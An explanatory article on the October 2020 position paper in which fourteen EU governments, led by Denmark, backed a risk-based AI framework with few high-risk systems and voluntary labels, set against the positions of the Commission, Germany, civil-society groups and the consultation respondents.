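# "Innovative and trustworthy AI: two sides of the same coin": the position paper of fourteen EU governments, October 2020

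## The fourteen governments and how the paper came about

*Innovative and Trustworthy AI* is a position paper of a few pages in which 14 EU member states, led by Denmark, set out how they thought the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence. It became public in October 2020, six months before the European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act. The governments supported a common EU framework that bases obligations on risk, but they wanted binding requirements for only a few AI systems. For the rest, they wanted to rely largely on voluntary measures, such as labels and self-regulation by companies.

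### An informal paper at an early stage

Officials in Brussels call a text like this a non-paper, an informal document in which governments state a position with no formal or legal status. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE used that word in *Fostering global collaboration towards trustworthy AI* (2020), and the Danish business ministry put it in the name of the file it posted online. The signatories wrote "position paper" at the top. Under either name, nobody votes on such a document, no institution has to answer it, and a government that signs one can still vote the other way later.

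The paper's timing mattered because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet proposed a law on AI in October 2020, and basic definitions were still open. The fourteen governments were writing to the people who would draft the proposal. Once the Commission proposes a law of this kind, the proposal goes to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, and to the directly elected European Parliament. Both can amend it, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text.

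### The Commission's plan of February 2020

The European Commission had already indicated its general approach in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020, in which it laid out policy options and invited governments, companies and the public to respond. Half of the paper dealt with investment, and the other half outlined a law. Several member states were already exploring national AI rules, and the Commission argued that diverging rules would make it harder for companies to sell AI across the single market.

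The sketched law would place binding requirements only on high-risk AI. Companies and authorities would have to train such systems on sufficiently broad and representative data, keep records of that data and of their methods, explain what the systems can and cannot do, make them robust and accurate, and provide for human oversight. They would also have to show that they had met these requirements in a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The Danish Government's *Grund- og nærhedsnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg*, a March 2020 memorandum to the Danish parliament, describes the assessment as borrowed from EU product law, with testing, inspection and certification.

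Much therefore depended on which systems would count as high-risk. The Commission proposed that a system would qualify only if both its sector and its use were risky. The law would contain a closed list of risky sectors, which would be reviewed periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and employment services. To assess the use, regulators would consider whether the system could affect people's legal rights, whether it could injure or kill them, and whether they could reasonably avoid its effects. The Commission gave the example of appointment scheduling in a hospital. Healthcare would be on the list, but a flaw in the scheduling software would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify a law, so the software would not count as high-risk.

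A test that requires both conditions also misses dangerous uses in sectors that are not on the list. The Commission addressed this with exceptions. AI would always count as high-risk when used for recruitment, in situations that affect workers' rights, or for remote biometric identification or other intrusive surveillance. Remote biometric identification means establishing who people are at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The Commission also suggested adding some applications that affect consumer rights.

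All other AI would remain subject to existing law, and its providers could apply for a voluntary label to show that a system is trustworthy. The Danish Government recorded two possible designs in its memorandum. Providers might sign up to the same requirements as high-risk systems, or to a separate set written for the label. Under either design, the requirements would bind providers once they joined.

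Much of the October paper is consistent with this plan, though readers who start with the paper can easily mistake it for an attack. The Commission had itself proposed to regulate by risk, to confine the new duties to a high-risk class and to offer a label for the rest. The remaining dispute was over how large the high-risk class would be and how much voluntary measures could achieve outside it.

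### From a Danish consultation response to a joint position

The Danish government sent the White Paper out for comment in Denmark the day after the Commission published it. Thirteen organisations replied, including industry federations, the consumer council and the association of municipalities. By 17 March the government had told parliament that it would work for a framework that combined ethical and responsible AI with innovation and competitiveness.

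The Danish Government's formal answer to the Commission followed in June. The Danish business ministry forwarded it to parliament's business committee on 17 June (Erhvervsministeriet, 2020). In the general comments, the government backed a proportionate, risk-based framework at the European level. In a much longer annex, it wrote that high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule", a phrase that also appeared in the fourteen governments' paper that autumn.

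Five days later Denmark hosted a video meeting of the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced EU states. The Nomad Today's *Digitally advanced EU states to discuss use of artificial intelligence* (2020) lists ten members: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. All ten signed a declaration dated 22 June 2020, in which the D9+ (2020) promised to approach other member states "in order to formulate a joint position". The October paper looks very much like that joint position.

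In the declaration, the ten governments called for a single market for AI, a risk-based approach and a framework that would be clear, operable and futureproof. They did not mention labels, self-regulation or how many systems should count as high-risk. The October paper covers all three, and the Danish annex is the obvious possible source, since Denmark had "strongly" supported a European label there as well. Shared wording cannot prove who drafted which sentence, and "hand in hand", which appears in the March memorandum, the June response, the declaration and the October paper, is a phrase any official might use. The shared phrase "the exception rather than the rule", used about the same category of AI, is less likely to be a coincidence. Press reports also named Denmark as the initiator.

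Between June and October, France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain joined the ten, and none of the ten dropped out.

The exact date of the paper is uncertain because the copy on the Czech government's website is undated. The ministers probably signed it between July and the end of September 2020. Robert Troy, who signed for Ireland, took up his post only at the start of July, and Philippe de Backer, who signed for Belgium, left office on 1 October, when a new Belgian government came in. The paper probably became public around 8 October, when *Politico* reported that the group had sent an unofficial document to the Commission.

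### Who signed and who did not

The offices below are as the signatories gave them. The populations, used in the voting calculations further down, are official figures for 1 January 2020.

| State | Signatory | Office | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Simon Kollerup | Minister of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs | 5.8 |
| Belgium | Philippe de Backer | Minister of the Digital Agenda, Telecommunication, Post and Privacy | 11.5 |
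| Czech Republic | Karel Havlíček | Deputy Prime Minister | 10.7 |
| Finland | Mika Lintilä | Minister of Economic Affairs | 5.5 |
| France | Cédric O | Secretary of State for digital transition and electronic communications | 67.1 |
| Estonia | Raul Siem | Minister of Foreign Trade and Information Technology | 1.3 |
| Ireland | Robert Troy | Minister of State for Trade Promotion, Digital and Company Regulation | 5.0 |
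| Latvia | Juris Pūce | Minister for Environmental Protection and Regional Development | 1.9 |
| Luxembourg | Xavier Bettel | Prime Minister and Minister for Communication and Media | 0.6 |
| Netherlands | Mona Keijzer | State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy | 17.4 |
| Poland | Marek Zagórski | Minister of Digital Affairs | 38.0 |
| Portugal | André Aragão de Azevedo | Secretary of State for the Digital Transition | 10.3 |
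| Spain | Carme Artigas Brugal | Secretary of Digitization and Artificial Intelligence | 47.3 |
| Sweden | Krister Nilsson | State Secretary for Foreign Trade and Nordic Affairs | 10.3 |

The titles on the paper give eleven of the fourteen signatories economic, trade or digital portfolios. The other three are Luxembourg's prime minister, Bettel, who was also minister for digitalisation; the Czech deputy prime minister, Havlíček, who was also minister of industry and trade; and the Latvian minister. De Backer had privacy in his title, but no minister of justice, the interior or labour signed. Those ministries usually deal with policing and employment, the fields in which the Commission had placed its exceptions for biometric identification and recruitment. The signatures do not show whether those ministers agreed with their colleagues.

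In three of the D9+ states, someone more senior signed the paper than had signed the June declaration. Estonia's signatory changed from its chief information officer to a minister, Poland's from an undersecretary to a minister, and the Czech Republic's from a deputy minister to the deputy prime minister.

Thirteen member states did not sign: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Germany's absence is the most conspicuous, because it was the largest member state and chaired the ministers' meetings in the second half of 2020 as holder of the Council's rotating presidency. Italy was the third largest member state. A missing signature is weak evidence of a government's position, since the government may have disagreed with the text, preferred to stay neutral, or never been invited to sign.

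### How the press and the lobbies read it

*Politico* presented the paper as a warning against over-regulation from countries that would rather rely on existing rules and flexible instruments. *EU nations call for 'soft law solutions' in future Artificial Intelligence regulation*, a press item on the website Justicia, suggested that the preference for soft law (rules without binding force) might conflict with Germany's position. Research Professional News highlighted the ministers' call for an evidence-based approach. In *Attention EU regulators* (2020), posted on 21 October, the digital-rights organisations EDRi and Access Now wrote of a "strong anti-regulation position" among member states. DIGITALEUROPE, reporting on a round table it had held on 20 October, cited the paper as support for new rules for high-risk uses.

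These descriptions cannot all be right. "Anti-regulation" goes too far, because the fourteen governments did ask for legislation wherever existing law leaves serious risks uncovered. DIGITALEUROPE was closest to the paper's wording on that point. The soft-law headlines were accurate but incomplete, because the signatories wanted to "turn to soft law solutions" as a supplement to existing legislation.

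A report by IAPP (2020), a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasted the fourteen governments' soft-law approach with the Council presidency's call for AI policy based on fundamental rights. It also quoted Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who did not think the EU should "create a special law" for AI. In his view, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already covered most of the privacy questions. The president of Portugal's data protection authority agreed with him. On whether to legislate, the fourteen governments were closer to the Commission than these two regulators were.

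### What the fourteen could do in the Council

The fourteen governments were one short of the number needed to carry a law of this kind through the Council, although they were a majority of the 27 member states. Such a law needs a qualified majority of at least 15 states that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states can block it if they hold more than 35% of the population. Any thirteen states can also block it, whatever their size, because only fourteen are then left to vote for it.

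In January 2020 the EU had about 448 million inhabitants, so 65% came to 291 million and 35% to 157 million.

| Group | States | Population (millions) | Share of EU | Could pass a law | Could block a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten D9+ states | 10 | 106 | 24% | No | No |
| The fourteen | 14 | 233 | 52% | No | Yes |
| The other thirteen | 13 | 215 | 48% | No | Yes |

The ten D9+ states could not have blocked a law on their own, but the group could once it expanded after June. Adding France alone would have raised its share of the EU's population to about 39%, enough for a blocking minority, and Spain, Portugal and Latvia brought it far above the threshold.

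The fourteen governments were one state and about 58 million people short of the majority needed to pass a law in the Council. Adding either Germany or Italy would have been enough, though Italy would have brought them only slightly above the required 65% of the EU's population. Without either, they would have needed at least six of the remaining eleven states. In every case, the law would also have needed the Parliament's approval.

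All of this assumes that the fourteen governments would vote in line with the paper on a text that nobody had yet written. Signing a non-paper does not commit a government to vote a certain way, and governments that agree on general principles can split over a single article. If the fourteen did vote together, though, the Commission could not get an AI law through the Council without them.

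## What the paper asks for and the reasoning behind it

The fourteen governments made their requests because they expected companies to grow faster in a large market with common rules, and people to use AI more readily if they could trust it.

### One market, and existing law first

Like the Commission, Denmark and 13 other EU member states wanted to prevent diverging national rules. They proposed two familiar EU remedies, harmonisation (the same rules in every country) and mutual recognition (one country accepts what another has approved). The argument is strongest for small companies. A start-up in Tallinn may be able to afford one legal analysis and one certification, but not 27 of each. The governments also thought a single framework would help public authorities in different countries work together on AI.

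The fourteen governments wanted the EU to review its existing law before adding to it. Companies that used AI in 2020 already had to obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), product safety law and anti-discrimination law. A second rule on the same matter would cost companies money and might contradict the first, without protecting anyone better. Research, experiments and pilot projects could show where the existing rules fell short, and the EU would then legislate to fill those gaps. The governments said that all AI, high-risk or not, must comply with the GDPR.

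The annex to Denmark's June 2020 response had given an example of overlap, a possible new requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Danish Government doubted that this would empower anyone, partly because the GDPR already requires companies to disclose automated decision-making when they collect personal data. It also thought the experience with the GDPR showed that lawmakers should write clearly from the start, because companies had needed so much guidance afterwards.

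The fourteen governments did not say who should carry out the review or by when, so a government that wanted to delay legislation could have used the request to do so. Denmark's annex suggests a more constructive purpose, because it treats the review as part of writing the new framework.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The governments asked for clear definitions of both AI and serious risk. Denmark had been more specific about AI in June. It thought the White Paper's definition covered everything from statistical models to neural networks, and it wanted the statistical models left out. A bank that scores loan applicants with a simple formula fitted to past loans would then not be using AI in the legal sense. This would have spared many companies that had used such formulas for decades. But a bank can refuse someone a loan with a simple formula just as effectively as with a neural network,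 and elsewhere in the annex Denmark asked for "technology neutral" requirements and more attention to what an application is for. The joint paper does not repeat Denmark's request to exclude statistical models.

The fourteen governments wanted the high-risk classification to be the exception because they thought binding requirements would slow down useful products as well as dangerous ones. Denmark had pointed out that AI could also do much good in critical sectors such as health. A clear boundary between high-risk and other AI would help small companies in particular, since they could find out cheaply whether the new requirements applied to them.

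The governments changed their emphasis between June and October on how to draw that boundary. In June, Denmark called the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use "a good starting point", because a closed list of sectors would make the law predictable. In October, the fourteen wrote that sector and use alone could not settle what counts as a serious risk. They argued that such a test would probably classify too much AI as risky and would reflect only the sectors where companies already used AI. They wanted regulators to consider the potential impact of a risk and its probability as well. This did not reverse Denmark's position, since it had already warned in June of grey zones in the two-part test and asked for a "built-in risk assessment" that would cover probability and both individual and societal risks.

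The text could mean that impact and probability should be added to sector and use as a third condition, or that they should replace the list of sectors. The governments complain that the test would catch too much, although a test with two conditions already gives a smaller class than either condition would alone. The complaint makes sense if a third condition is meant to remove harmless systems, and the governments' wording, that one must "also qualify" the assessment in this way, supports the first reading. But they also want to keep up with new sectors, and a third condition can never bring in a system from a sector that is not on the list. For that, impact and probability would have to replace the list, and the high-risk class could then grow.

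### Three tools under two tests

The governments gave no formula, but an example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose regulators rate the impact of a harm from 1 (a nuisance) to 100 (death), multiply that rating by the number of uses per 1,000 that cause the harm, and treat a score of 100 or more as high-risk. The CV-ranking tool belongs to a supermarket chain, and retail is not on the list of risky sectors.

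| Tool | White Paper's test | Impact | Harms per 1,000 uses | Score | High-risk by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment software | Not high-risk: risky sector, harmless use | 2 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Diagnostic tool that decides alone | High-risk: risky sector and use | 80 | 5 | 400 | Yes |
| Diagnostic tool with a doctor who corrects four errors in five | High-risk: risky sector and use | 80 | 1 | 80 | No |
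| CV-ranking tool | High-risk, but only through the exception for recruitment | 15 | 30 | 450 | Yes |

The Commission needed a special exception to cover the CV-ranking tool, and Denmark was wary of such exceptions because they could make the law less certain. The governments' test of impact and probability covers the tool without an exception, and it would also cover a use that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

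The diagnostic tool is a harder case. In June the Danish Government wanted stricter rules for applications that make decisions autonomously than for those that only support a human decision, and it wanted the risk assessment to take built-in human oversight into account. It also wanted the law to require human oversight of high-risk AI, so that a doctor would have the final say in a diagnosis. These requests can conflict, because the doctor's involvement may take the tool out of the high-risk class and so remove the legal requirement to involve a doctor. Regulators could avoid this by assessing each tool's risk as if it operated without human oversight and then deciding how much oversight it needs, but Denmark did not propose that.

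The scores also depend heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 50, the diagnostic tool with a doctor becomes high-risk again. If regulators rate a lost chance of a job at 3 instead of 15, the CV-ranking tool falls to 90 and is no longer high-risk. If one booking error in 1,000 also delays a cancer check, with an impact of 60, even the appointment software reaches 100. The governments asked for "an objective methodology", but nobody can measure how bad it is to lose a chance of a job, and nobody yet knows how often a new product will fail. A company can look up its sector on a list in a minute, but it would need much longer to estimate a probability, and an authority might disagree with the result. This is a drawback for governments that also wanted legal certainty for small companies, and it is probably why they asked for practical guidance alongside the risk assessment.

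### What the law would do and what soft law would do

For high-risk systems, Denmark accepted a good deal of regulation. In its annex, it called the requirements sketched in the White Paper a good basis. Notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to check products, would carry out the conformity assessments, and companies would need to have their systems recertified after a significant change. Denmark proposed giving small companies priority at the notified bodies rather than an exemption, because it expected their customers to demand a certificate anyway.

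Denmark wanted to limit the regulatory burden. Companies would show their data and algorithms to the authorities if necessary but would not have to publish them. Developers and users of AI would judge for themselves whether they needed certification, and systems still in testing might not need it. On remote biometric identification, Denmark wanted "a very cautious approach", with use allowed only in strictly limited cases such as criminal investigations, and it reserved its position on new rules until it had seen a proposal.

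The joint paper has none of this detail, though it mentions a certification procedure. Denmark and 13 other EU member states said more about soft law. They listed self-regulation, voluntary labels, other voluntary practices and technical standards as supplements to laws that guarantee essential safety and security. Their best argument for these tools is that lawmakers who write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology may regulate the wrong thing and then need years to correct it. Companies and standards bodies can revise a voluntary code much sooner, and regulators can learn from it where the problems are before they legislate.

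The paper is least clear about how far soft law should go. In one passage the governments call for legislation wherever existing law does not deal with "risks to individuals or to society". Two paragraphs later they describe the aim as managing "serious risks" that existing law cannot sufficiently address. Suppose a program that assigns pupils to remedial classes sometimes makes mistakes, which cause moderate harm and which no current law covers. The EU should legislate under the first passage, but could leave the matter to a code of conduct under the second. Denmark's annex has a sentence very close to the first passage that includes the word "serious". The text does not show whether the fourteen dropped the word on purpose.

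The paper can fairly be called "light-touch" because the governments wanted to regulate few systems and rely mostly on voluntary measures for the others, but they did not want to leave serious risks to voluntary measures.

### Why trust was supposed to pay

The title, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reflects the argument that demand for AI depends on trust, because people who distrust AI will not buy or use it. If buyers can also tell trustworthy systems from the rest, the companies that make them will sell more, and their competitors will have a reason to improve. European companies would be the first to offer such systems and could present themselves abroad as the trustworthy alternative. On this view, governments do not have to choose between innovation and protection, because companies can profit from providing protection.

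| Step in the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| People take up AI only if they trust it | An assertion, with public-private projects during the pandemic as the only example |
| Buyers who can recognise trustworthy AI will choose it | None in the joint paper; a Danish survey of consumers' intentions in Denmark's annex |
| Companies will go beyond the law to win these buyers | An assumption |
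| European companies will gain a first-mover advantage worldwide | An assumption; the governments wrote that they were "convinced" |

Two Danish authorities, one for business and one for competition and consumers, carried out the 2019 survey, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs in *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way* (2019). More than 80% of consumers said they would avoid shopping at a company if they suspected it handled their data irresponsibly, and 65% said a label would influence their choice.

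These numbers are high, but they measure what people said they would do. The questions were about how companies handle data, not about AI, and the respondents were Danish consumers, whereas many buyers of AI are companies and public authorities. The two figures also don't show whether anyone would pay more for a labelled product. Experience with ordinary shopping labels is another reason for caution. Dansk Erhverv, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, found in *I 2022 var prisen på krisen vigtigere end mærker* that labels had become less important to shoppers since 2018, probably because of inflation and perhaps because the labels did not match what people cared about. It also thought that having so many labels could put people off. Dansk Erhverv had no obvious motive to play labels down, since it was one of the organisations behind the Danish data seal.

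Even if every step holds, the argument does not by itself favour voluntary measures, because binding rules can create trust too. A voluntary label also lets a company stand out from its competitors, which it cannot do by obeying a rule that binds them all. But this advantage shrinks as more companies earn the label, and the governments hoped trustworthiness would be built into "any given AI solution".

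### The label and the Danish seal

The joint paper describes the European label in a few sentences, as a way for citizens, companies and public administrations to see which applications to trust. The Danish Government's earlier annex contains a working design, based on a Danish prototype. The prototype sorts companies into four groups by the complexity of their organisation and data, and each group has its own criteria, which vary in strictness. Denmark recommended a similar system for Europe. Small companies could start with the most relevant criteria and add the rest step by step. As in the Commission's plan, the criteria would become binding once a company had the label.

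Denmark also wanted the criteria to be clearly easier to meet than the requirements for high-risk AI. Otherwise every developer might in practice follow the high-risk rules, and keeping the high-risk class small would achieve little. An EU agency could draft the criteria and national bodies could check compliance, as in the EU's cybersecurity certification. Alternatively, industry bodies could run the scheme.

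A government-appointed expert group on data ethics recommended a label in November 2018, and an IT security board recommended one for IT security in January 2019. KL.7, a behavioural-design firm, then ran a four-week "sprint" in August and September 2019 to develop the prototype, which it documented in *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning*. According to DataEthics.eu's *Danish Companies Behind Seal For Digital Responsibility*, the firm emailed a questionnaire to 36 experts on data use and 20 on data security, and dropped every criterion that scored below "important" on average. The final eight criteria included fair and unbiased algorithms.

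Simon Kollerup, the minister who later signed the joint paper for Denmark, presented the prototype on 31 October 2019. The Danish Industry Foundation gave 18 million kroner, and three business organisations agreed to finish the scheme, with the Danish Consumer Council on its board. The ministry expected a launch in the first half of 2020. By June 2020 the government expected it at the end of the year, but the seal, called D-mærket or the D-seal, did not start until 22 September 2021. So when the fourteen governments recommended a European label in October 2020, no Danish company had yet earned the seal that was to serve as a model.

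The finished seal also differs from what the governments had described. Jensen (2021), the seal's director, stressed in *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse* that it certifies companies, not specific products or services. Customers can learn from it that a company generally handles data and algorithms responsibly, but not whether a particular AI system is any good. Much of the seal has little to do with AI. One of the first companies to receive it was Vissevasse, a small web shop for posters, cards and games. DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability* lists "reliable algorithms & AI" as one of eight criteria, with others such as staff awareness and suppliers' IT security. The number of criteria depends on a company's size, business model, use of data and IT, and impact on people, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools &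 Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

In 2019 DataEthics.eu objected that the business organisations would run the seal's secretariat and thus audit themselves. It had advised the government to make the auditing independent. When the seal launched, the secretariat assessed applicants and checked them annually, but there were still no external independent audits. DataEthics.eu now called this "a very good beginning", but by then one of its people had joined the seal's advisory board and helped to write three of the criteria.

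Few figures on the seal's uptake are public. Information Age reported in *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* that more than 50 companies were going through certification at the launch. In May 2023 the organisation behind the seal, D-mærket (2023), wrote that it wanted people to rely on the seal as they rely on Denmark's organic food label or the Nordic Swan environmental label. It was still starting projects to make companies and consumers aware of the seal. Low awareness would be unsurprising, since Dansk Erhverv's *Mærkningsordninger i den danske detailhandel* (2021) found that few consumers tend to know labels run by companies and industries themselves.

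Companies could apparently still get the seal in April 2026, when SecureFirst's *What is the D-mark?* (2026) explained how to apply. SecureFirst sells the kind of security training that the seal requires, so it has an interest in presenting the seal as important, and it does not say how many companies hold it. None of these figures and descriptions show whether customers chose a company because it had the seal, and the governments' case for a label depended on customers doing so.

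## The case for stricter rules and the evidence on the disputed points

In its June 2020 response to the White Paper, the German government also said that people would use AI only if they trusted it, but it expected binding rules to create much of that trust. The digital-rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, which replied directly to the fourteen governments that October, wanted to go further than Germany.

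### Germany wanted more than two levels of risk

The German government's *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* objected mainly to the Commission's plan to add no new requirements for systems below the high-risk line. The Commission had admitted that existing law missed some of the problems with AI, so Germany doubted that existing law was enough for these systems. It proposed a scale with more than two levels, where requirements would increase with the severity and probability of harm. Applications that could do no harm would face no specific checks.

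Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already proposed such a scale. It had five levels that applied across all sectors, with a full or partial ban at the top, according to the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. On a scale like this, the program that assigns pupils to remedial classes could fall in the middle and be subject to a few duties, such as documentation.

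Denmark and 13 other EU member states had a reason to prefer two risk levels, because every extra level adds a boundary for companies to argue about. That is a fair argument against five levels but a weaker one against three, because regulators who have already estimated impact and probability, as the fourteen governments wanted, could sort the results into three groups almost as easily as into two.

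The fourteen governments wanted to revise the White Paper's two-part test because they thought it would cover too much AI. Germany also wanted to revise it, but thought it would cover too little. Germany took the Commission's exceptions for recruitment and remote biometric identification as a sign that the test needed rethinking and perhaps widening.

Germany asked for a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and other incidents involving them. It wrote that these duties would burden its security authorities excessively, because almost all the AI they use is high-risk, and suggested that one central body keep their register. Germany also wanted a mandatory conformity assessment for high-risk systems before sale and after significant changes, which Denmark had accepted too.

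Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) covers the German government's stricter demands but not the rest of its position. The government also warned against overregulation, suggested exemptions for research and welcomed the voluntary label. It wanted companies to renew the label regularly and to face enforceable penalties for misusing it.

### EDRi and Access Now wanted developers to carry the burden of proof

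EDRi and Access Now agreed with the fourteen governments that regulators need an objective method for assessing risk, but objected that the governments had already decided what the result should be. They argued that risk classes exist to protect people's rights, so keeping the high-risk class small cannot be the goal.

This is a good objection, but even an objective method needs a threshold, and regulators cannot determine by measurement where to set it. The fourteen governments could reply that the threshold should reflect the cost of the requirements as well as the harm they prevent.

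EDRi and Access Now also wanted developers and deployers to have to prove that their systems respect human rights, because people who think an AI system has violated their rights usually have to show how it harmed them. That can be difficult. Someone who stays away from a protest because the city uses live facial recognition, for example, has lost some freedom but could hardly quantify the loss. The two organisations wanted every AI system, whatever its risk, to have an impact assessment that the public could read and challenge. They also wanted bans on systems that inherently violate rights, and better enforcement of existing data protection law.

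They rejected the idea that innovation is good in itself. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar argument and calls legislation a "cornerstone" of AI's long-term viability.

The fourteen governments also wanted a certification procedure for high-risk AI, so developers would have had to show that these systems met the requirements under either plan. The two sides disagree about all the other systems. Many of these are spam filters and stock forecasts, for which a published human rights assessment would probably reveal very little.

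The governments wanted evidence before legislating, and this part of their position is harder to defend. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, describes robust evidence of harm from AI as scarce, because data and ways of monitoring the technology were lacking. A government may therefore wait a long time for evidence, whether or not AI is harming people. Germany's incident reports would have helped only partly, because they would have covered high-risk systems, which the law would regulate anyway, and the governments needed evidence about other systems.

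### The Parliament's resolution

The day before EDRi and Access Now published their reply, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on AI. Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) records 559 votes in favour, 44 against and 88 abstentions. Members wanted a mandatory assessment for high-risk AI, a European certificate for systems that passed, a right to redress and limits on biometric recognition. An independent public body in each member state would carry out the checks. The resolution was not binding on the Commission.

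The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the committee text behind the resolution, dates from 8 October, around the day the fourteen governments' paper became public. Like the fourteen governments, the committee wanted to avoid over-regulation by closing only existing gaps in the law, expected trustworthy AI to give Europe a competitive advantage, asked for criteria for labelling AI, and accepted soft law where legislation would be premature. But it invoked the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before they have full proof of harm, and it thought ethical guidelines alone could not make companies act fairly.

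EDRi and Access Now called the Parliament's approach "laissez-faire". They complained that it drew no red lines, even against indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places, and that it relied on better datasets to prevent discrimination. The label "laissez-faire" fits poorly, since the Parliament wanted mandatory certification under a public authority. The complaint about red lines is stronger, because certification doesn't address the objection that some systems should not be used at all.

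### Where the sides disagreed

| Question | The fourteen governments | Germany | EDRi and Access Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| How broad should the definition of AI be? | Clear; Denmark had wanted to exclude statistical models | Broad enough for as many applications as possible | Their demands cover all applications of AI |
| Do systems below high risk need binding duties? | Only where existing law leaves a gap | Yes, in proportion to risk | Yes, an impact assessment for each |
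| Who must prove safety? | The provider, if the system is high-risk | The provider, if the system is high-risk; perhaps also easier proof for people harmed | The developer or deployer, always |
| What creates trust? | Existing law, new law for serious gaps, and voluntary labels | Binding rules, with a label for low-risk AI | Binding obligations and bans |

The definition matters most in sensitive fields. The bank's simple scoring formula, which Denmark wanted to leave out, could count as high-risk AI under Germany's definition. Renda and colleagues screened 408 position papers from the White Paper consultation and found no consensus on the definition. At least 37 called the Commission's definition too broad, and at least 27 called it too narrow.

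Denmark and Germany disagreed on one concrete point about AI systems that are not high-risk. Germany thought the law might need to go beyond data protection rules and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Denmark doubted the value of this requirement.

### How the consultation respondents divided

The European Commission took responses to the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020, and Science|Business reported that it received 1,215. Of these, 42% wanted a new law on AI, 33% thought that changes to existing law could be enough, and 3% were satisfied with the law as it stood.

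The Commission also asked whether it should limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk AI, a question closer to the dispute over the fourteen governments' paper. The overall and small-company figures below come from the European Commission, the business figure from Science|Business, and the citizens' figure from *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026).

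| Respondents | For the limit | Against or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42.5% | 30.6% |
| Industry and business | 54.6% | No figure |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 51% | 21% |
| Citizens | 39% | No figure |

Among civil-society organisations, opponents outnumbered supporters. The fourteen governments could point to a plurality for limiting the new requirements, and to a majority among companies. Their favourite voluntary measure, a label, had less support. At least 52 of the 408 position papers discussed it, and Renda and colleagues counted at least 21 sceptics and 8 clear supporters. Some sceptics feared it would burden small companies, and others doubted it would work.

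Consultations attract people who already care about the subject, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. Lima and colleagues also criticise the questions for presenting the Commission's approach as the only option.

Their own study is better evidence of what ordinary people think. The team asked 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States about 48 AI systems, which two legally trained team members had classified under the AI Act. The participants saw at least moderate risk in all 48 and wanted binding rules for all of them, including those that the Act leaves to voluntary codes, but mostly opposed outright bans. They were closer to EDRi and Access Now than to the fourteen governments, which included France and Spain, on the duties, but further from the rights organisations on bans.

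The governments could answer that people who rate nearly everything as moderately risky are not separating dangerous systems from harmless ones, a possibility Lima and colleagues also raise. Under a law that followed these ratings closely, regulators would spend as much effort on a programming assistant as on a medical device.

### How many systems would be high-risk

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the requirements would apply to no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Legislators had not yet decided which uses would be high-risk, and the Commission based its estimate on the assumption that a category meant for exceptional circumstances would be small, not on a count of systems. The estimate is therefore not evidence that high-risk AI would be the exception.

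Renda and colleagues assumed a share of 10% in their cost calculations. The German MEP Axel Voss challenged this figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He noted that the sectors with high-risk uses account for up to 35% of the European economy, and asked whether the Commission had allowed for this. He also quoted the study's warning that the true share was unknown.

Voss's 35% measures the output of whole sectors, so it isn't a share of AI systems either. If healthcare is on the list, all its output counts, including work that involves no AI and software that only books appointments. The true share of high-risk systems could be far below 35% and still well above 5%.

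A reliable count would be difficult even now that the law exists. Lima and colleagues dropped systems from their list when the lawyers could not clearly classify them. One interviewee in Hacker, Kilian and Costas's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025) was still asking whether her company's products were prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. Civil-society organisations told the same researchers that unclear definitions might let companies put their systems in too low a risk class.

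The high-risk share also depends on how companies react. If they stop developing products that would be high-risk, the fourteen governments would get the small high-risk class they wanted, but with less of the innovation they meant to protect.

### What compliance would cost

Renda and colleagues estimated costs by listing the tasks each requirement involves, taking standard times from a German government model, and multiplying those times by an hourly wage. They assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, and discussed the results with experts and companies in workshops. The Commission used their figures but left two of the five requirements out of its main estimate for suppliers.

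| Requirement | Cost per system | In the Commission's main estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information about the system | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because good companies do this anyway |

All five add up to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The three the Commission kept come to €10,780, or about 6%. The Commission then subtracted roughly a third for work companies would have done without a law, to reach €6,000 to €7,000. People can therefore cite the same study to argue that the AI Act is expensive or that it is cheap.

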